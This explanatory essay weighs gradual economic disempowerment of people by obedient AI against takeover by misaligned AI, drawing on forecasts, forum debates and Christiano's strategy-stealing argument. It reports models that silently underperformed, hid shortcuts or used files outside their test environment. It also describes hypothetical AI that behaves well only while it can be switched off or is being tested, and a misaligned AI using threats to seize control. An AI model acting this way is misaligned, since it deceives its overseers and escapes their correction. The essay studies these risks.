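AI might therefore need about as much energy as it takes to feed a person, or only a seventeenth as much. The comparison leaves out the energy used to make chips and train models, and any work that needs a robot. It also leaves out the energy used for the worker's home, car and schooling. In total, the average American uses more than ten times the energy it takes to feed them.

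The gap is likely to widen in AI's favour. If the energy per task fell tenfold in another year, the higher AI figure would drop to about 2 kilowatt-hours, while people would still need as much food. But AI's total energy consumption has not fallen as AI has become more efficient, because companies keep finding new uses for AI.

The energy AI uses adds to what people already need, because a worker who loses a job to AI still has to eat. By contrast, when American farmers gave up a horse, they got back the roughly three acres of crops that had fed it.

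## Is this a greater danger than AI turning hostile?

Everything described so far could happen with AI that obeys its owners, whereas a hostile takeover would require AI with aims of its own. For example, a company might train an AI system to run its business, and the system might learn to gather resources for itself instead. It could behave well only as long as people were able to switch it off. Researchers call such a system *misaligned*.

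Which danger is greater depends on how likely each one is, how bad it would be and whether people could recover. A takeover by hostile AI could kill everyone, while displacement might leave people alive and comfortable. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a possible existential catastrophe even if people stay alive and prosperous. Its definition requires that people lose both their influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it, so a collapse in wages that governments later reversed would not qualify.

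### Why obedient AI might not be enough

Displacement doesn't require any AI system to have bad aims. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the systems need not disobey, misunderstand their instructions, revolt or collude. Suppose a pension fund tells its AI to earn the highest return, a manufacturer tells its AI to cut costs, and a ministry tells its AI to raise economic growth. The first system invests in companies with few employees, the second replaces the manufacturer's staff, and the third clears land for data centres. Each system has done what its owner asked, so the people who lose their jobs and homes cannot solve the problem by repairing a faulty system.

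For this reason, *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Mowshowitz describes two phases. In the first, people have to make AI do what they want. If they succeed, in the second they have to find a way to stay in control while AI becomes better than they are at almost everything.

Each step towards displacement can look like an improvement. Patients get a diagnosis sooner, taxpayers get their refunds the same day, and the economy grows. If an AI system copied itself onto outside computers, a government would have a reason to act immediately. It might never have such a reason with displacement, because no single hospital or tax office makes much difference by switching to AI.

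### A takeover could come first

Hostile AI might take over before economic competition has time to displace people. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping.

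Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. Even if the forecast is right, farms, hospitals and government offices would take years to reorganise, so a misaligned system might be able to seize control long before competition had moved most work and decisions to AI.

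*Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogues arguments from debates about AI, lists several reasons to doubt a sudden takeover. People develop AI step by step and can add safety controls as they go, and physical infrastructure limits how fast AI can improve. Physical limits would also slow displacement, but they would especially hinder an early takeover, because AI that still depended on people would endanger itself by attacking them.

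The order of events affects the comparison. Let h be the chance that a takeover happens first, and d the chance that displacement becomes permanent if no takeover happens. The overall chance of permanent displacement is then (1 − h)d, which is greater than the chance of a takeover only if d is greater than h/(1 − h).

| Chance that a takeover happens first | Displacement is more likely than a takeover if d is above |
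|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% or more | Impossible |

Someone who thinks a takeover is more likely than not should therefore consider it the more likely danger, whatever they believe about competition. People have much more reason to worry about displacement if they think companies will probably solve alignment.

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that a takeover is also more urgent. By the time people could see it coming, it might be too late, and powerful AI systems would be resisting attempts to stop it. Displacement would happen gradually, so people could study it along the way and use AI to help them respond. This is a good reason to work on takeover first, but it doesn't justify leaving displacement until later, because a government that wants to give decisions back to people needs officials who still know how to make them and voters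 who can still make it act.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Davidson also doubts that displacement would leave all of humanity powerless. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition may force owners to let AI run their businesses unsupervised, but it doesn't force them to give up the profits.

Davidson thinks only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. They would want to know if they were about to lose power, and honest AI advisers could tell them. Because there are so few of them and they would deal with one another repeatedly, they should be able to reach an agreement and punish anyone who broke it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

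A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* estimated about a 40 percent chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or of an extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. They thought a direct takeover by scheming AI was less likely, at about 10 percent after allowing for precautions.

These guesses disagree less than they seem to, because the 40 percent includes futures in which a few people keep control. Davidson thinks such futures are quite plausible, and accepts that they could come about without anyone trying to seize power, if the owners of AI let competition continue unchecked. His argument is therefore reassuring about humanity as a whole but not about most people. For a bookkeeper who has lost both a job and any say in government, it may matter little whether a few hundred people are in charge or nobody is.

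He also tried to make the best case against his own view by describing a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs. In it, people use AI systems that keep most of what they produce for the systems' own purposes, because anyone who refuses falls behind. Ideologies that welcome AI as humanity's successor become popular, partly because they justify what people are already doing.

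Rival countries can't agree to stop, because neither can check that the other's AI will keep a promise. Checking would require one country's AI to inspect the other's training data and code, and neither country will allow that. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though he still thinks such large cultural changes are unlikely.

### Would AI warn its owners?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar objection in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. If people have capable AI that does what they want, they can ask it what will happen. If it predicts that a certain way of running a company or a country will leave people powerless, they can choose another. Greenblatt thinks this could work even if people don't cooperate, because shareholders and politicians each want to keep their own power.

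One of the paper's authors replied that a warning is not enough if avoiding the danger is expensive. Rivals might then "walk into a trap with eyes wide open", as firms in the layoff trap do.

Another participant argued that AI that satisfies people's preferences will not make them wiser. Someone who doesn't want to question a cherished belief will get an assistant that doesn't challenge it. The problem is worse when nearly everyone has to make the right choice. If half of all governments let their AI negotiate a treaty to end a race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

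Companies may also have little reason to sell AI that tells people unwelcome truths. Davidson considers a future where customers prefer flattery and companies come to believe their own reassuring claims about their products. He doubts this would go very far, because AI has to be accurate when people can check its answers, and that accuracy might carry over to questions where they can't. Companies could also keep a more truthful model for their own use.

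Good advice also carries a risk. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that an AI system that can only talk gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. A company might test the system before release and find that no single answer could do much harm, but it would learn little from this about the risk to a user who, after a year of good advice, follows every suggestion.

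If the AI is honest and competent, following its advice could be the right choice. Davidson thinks it might be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI, and compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. But people who have stopped checking the advice might not notice if it got worse.

Greenblatt's argument works well for dangers that an owner can avoid alone. For example, a shareholder who learns that a new company structure would take away their vote can reject it. The argument works less well for dangers that an owner can avoid only if rivals avoid them too.

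### Could people copy whatever works for AI?

Aligned AI could also compete on people's behalf. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) examines the assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of influence. If this holds, people with aligned AI who start with 99 percent of the world's resources should be able to keep roughly that share.

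The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

Suppose an AI system with its own aims runs a company, reinvests all the profits and never waits for a person's approval. An investor could tell an aligned AI to run a rival company the same way and hand over the proceeds after 30 years. The investor would only have to own the company and still want the proceeds at the end, without needing to understand the business.

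Christiano lists many ways in which the assumption could fail, including these:

- *Alignment may be too hard.* He considers this the most important. If engineers can build powerful AI but can't make it serve people, then people can't use it to copy anything.
- *People are fragile.* They need food and clean air, so an AI system that doesn't need them could threaten people with a plague.
- *People can change their minds.* A rival doesn't have to defeat an AI that serves a person if it can persuade the person to want something else.
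- *Some AI systems may be more reckless.* They could take risks that people would never accept.
- *People care about other things.* Suppose unaligned AI has 1 percent of the world's resources and spends all of it on future influence, while people have 99 percent and spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI's share of influence would then be about 9 percent instead of 1.

An example with invented figures shows why recklessness matters. Suppose people and a misaligned AI have an even chance of winning a contest for control. Either side can instead make a threat that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of destroying everyone. The AI values winning at 10 and every other outcome at 0. The threat has an expected value of 6 to the AI and the even contest has an expected value of 5, so the AI prefers the threat.

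People also value winning at 10, but they value survival under the AI's control at 7. They can expect 4.2 if they wait for the AI to make its threat, 6 if they make the threat first, and 7 if they surrender. Both sides have the same options, but people do best to surrender because they care more about staying alive than the AI does.

Christiano expects some of these failures to cause only a limited loss. For instance, if people lose influence because they save too little, a majority could win some of it back by taxing savers. But in the comments on his post, he worried about people giving their resources to unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The researcher Wei Dai objected there that an AI that respects its owner's wishes may also have to respect the owner's mistakes, which an unaligned AI could exploit.

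If the assumption holds, people with resources benefit much more than people without them. An investor can copy a successful AI company's strategy, but a laid-off translator with no savings has nothing to invest. As with the argument about ownership, humanity as a whole could keep its share even if some people lost theirs.

### Would people interrupt the process?

*Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, objects that in gradual scenarios each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, while people do nothing to resist. Jedlička expects people who lose out to organise, and countries to adopt AI at different speeds. He also thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*, before the technology arrives. If this upheaval were strong enough, a prediction that AI will displace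 people could help to prevent the displacement.

Jedlička's own historical cases only partly support this. The Luddites broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. He concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The British government used soldiers against both movements and executed or transported many of those involved.

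Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won rules that prevent studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. The strike worked because studios still needed writers. AGI would remove this source of power, so people have the best chance of interrupting displacement before AI can do their work.

Jedlička notes that the workers under threat today are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier workers. Widespread opposition to data centres also shows that people can resist AI before most of them have lost anything to it.

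But some of the social forces he describes could speed up displacement. In one experiment he cites, children bonded within days with robots that offered touch and warmth but did not speak, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. People who grow attached to AI may defend it against restrictions, as may workers whose jobs depend on the AI industry. Jedlička expects conflict between supporters and opponents of restrictions.

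He is also right that countries will adopt AI differently. The European Union, for example, may protect workers more than the United States does. This could stop displacement or only delay it, depending on whether the more cautious countries can withstand economic and military competition from the others.

The critique makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflicts it predicts. Jedlička acknowledges that a government could suppress a revolt, delaying change for decades or setting a society's path permanently. He also accepts that AI systems could attempt a takeover whatever the public did.

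### Would a peaceful loss of power be so bad?

Barnett, who predicted that wages might fall below subsistence, has argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be a good thing. Like Millidge, he compares people to the aristocracy, but he stresses that aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off as they lost power, and that most other people gained. Barnett thinks people could similarly prosper alongside AI systems that had different goals and a growing share of power. They could live off what they own, as retired people do, and the law would protect them. Any individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of it.

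He adds that AI systems may deserve moral consideration. If they have experiences and interests, a future in which they flourish could be valuable even if people no longer control it.

Critics asked what would make far more capable AI systems obey such laws. Chimpanzees could not have protected their habitat by passing a law against human settlement. The critics also doubted that people's investments would keep pace with those of AI systems.

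The comparison with retired people has another weakness. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old and often have parents who are already old. AI systems would have neither reason to support people. Aristocrats could also join the group that overtook them, since their children could become engineers or marry into industrial families, but people could not become AI systems in the same way.

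Barnett's moral argument is harder to settle, because nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences. If they don't, people could give up control of the future without anyone gaining from it.

*Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* is also optimistic about trade with AI. It proposes that humanity own the future in common and charge AI systems for the parts they use, much as a land tax charges landowners. But it concedes that none of this matters if AI kills people and takes their property. Barnett's argument likewise applies only to a peaceful transition, which competition could make harder to achieve.

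### How the two dangers combine

The same competition that displaces people also gives companies a reason to hurry safety work. Suppose one company tests each new model for six months and its rival tests for one. If the rival's models seem safe, the rival wins customers who want the latest AI, which pressures the careful company to test less. Competition is also part of Leonard Dung's case for expecting an AI takeover in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*. One of his premises is that if people can build AI capable of disempowering humanity, incentives and coordination problems will ensure that someone does.

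Haste would matter less if alignment were reliable. In reports from the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe models that did worse work on some tasks without saying so, took shortcuts without mentioning them, or used files from outside their test environment. These cases show that developers can't yet count on a model to do its best or to report honestly what it did, though they don't show that the models were planning to seize power.

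Some evidence is encouraging. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that basic methods for supervising strong AI with weaker AI have worked better than Greenblatt expected.

These faults become more serious as people leave the workplace. An accountant whose AI assistant hides the fact that a file is missing may be annoyed, but can look for it. If AI runs the whole tax office, the problem might never be discovered. Small faults like this could make AI serve people badly even if it never tried to take over.

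Davidson doubts that mild misalignment would last. Companies could assign millions of AI systems to fixing it, and reasonably well-aligned systems would help to make their successors better aligned. Badly misaligned systems might sabotage the work, but then the main danger would again be a takeover. He allows that mild misalignment could persist, for example if companies knew how to fix it but chose not to.

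Displacement could also make a takeover easier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how organisations that let AI set the pace need more AI to keep up, until people have lost the skills to take back control and the economy can't run without AI. Switching it off would then do more and more economic damage.

Suppose a takeover would do 100 units of harm to a country, and switching off its AI would reliably prevent one. If switching it off does 1 unit of harm, the government should do so when it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 1 percent. If the whole economy has come to depend on AI and switching it off does 40 units of harm, the government should wait until the chance is above 40 percent. A misaligned system could then behave much more suspiciously before the government had good reason to stop it.

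The system would also have more to gain, because it could take over an economy that works without people. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* says he studies gradual disempowerment in large part because he thinks it increases the risk of a takeover, much as a race between developers does.

It is therefore misleading to treat the two dangers as competing priorities. Preventing misalignment would remove the main cause of a takeover, but people could still be displaced. Keeping people able to do essential work would help against both dangers.

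### What should change a reader's mind

Some observations over the next few years would make one danger look greater than the other, or both look smaller:

| Observation | How it should change the comparison |
|---|---|
| Models pursue the same hidden aim across unrelated tasks and behave well only when they detect a test | A takeover is more likely |
| AI research speeds up greatly while robots and reorganised firms remain rare | A takeover is more likely to come first |
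| Researchers secretly train bad aims into models, and other researchers keep finding them as models improve | Displacement is more likely to be the greater danger |
| Firms and governments that keep people in charge fall behind, although everyone's AI obeys | Displacement is more likely |
| Courts let AI systems own companies and keep the profits | Both are more likely |
| Countries that restrict AI keep up with those that don't | Displacement is less likely |
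| Governments take important decisions back from AI without serious disruption | Both are less likely |

Governments could start testing the last of these now. Once a year, a tax office or hospital could run its less urgent services without AI for a week and record how much its staff could still do. If they managed less each year, the public would have a warning of displacement that it might otherwise never get.
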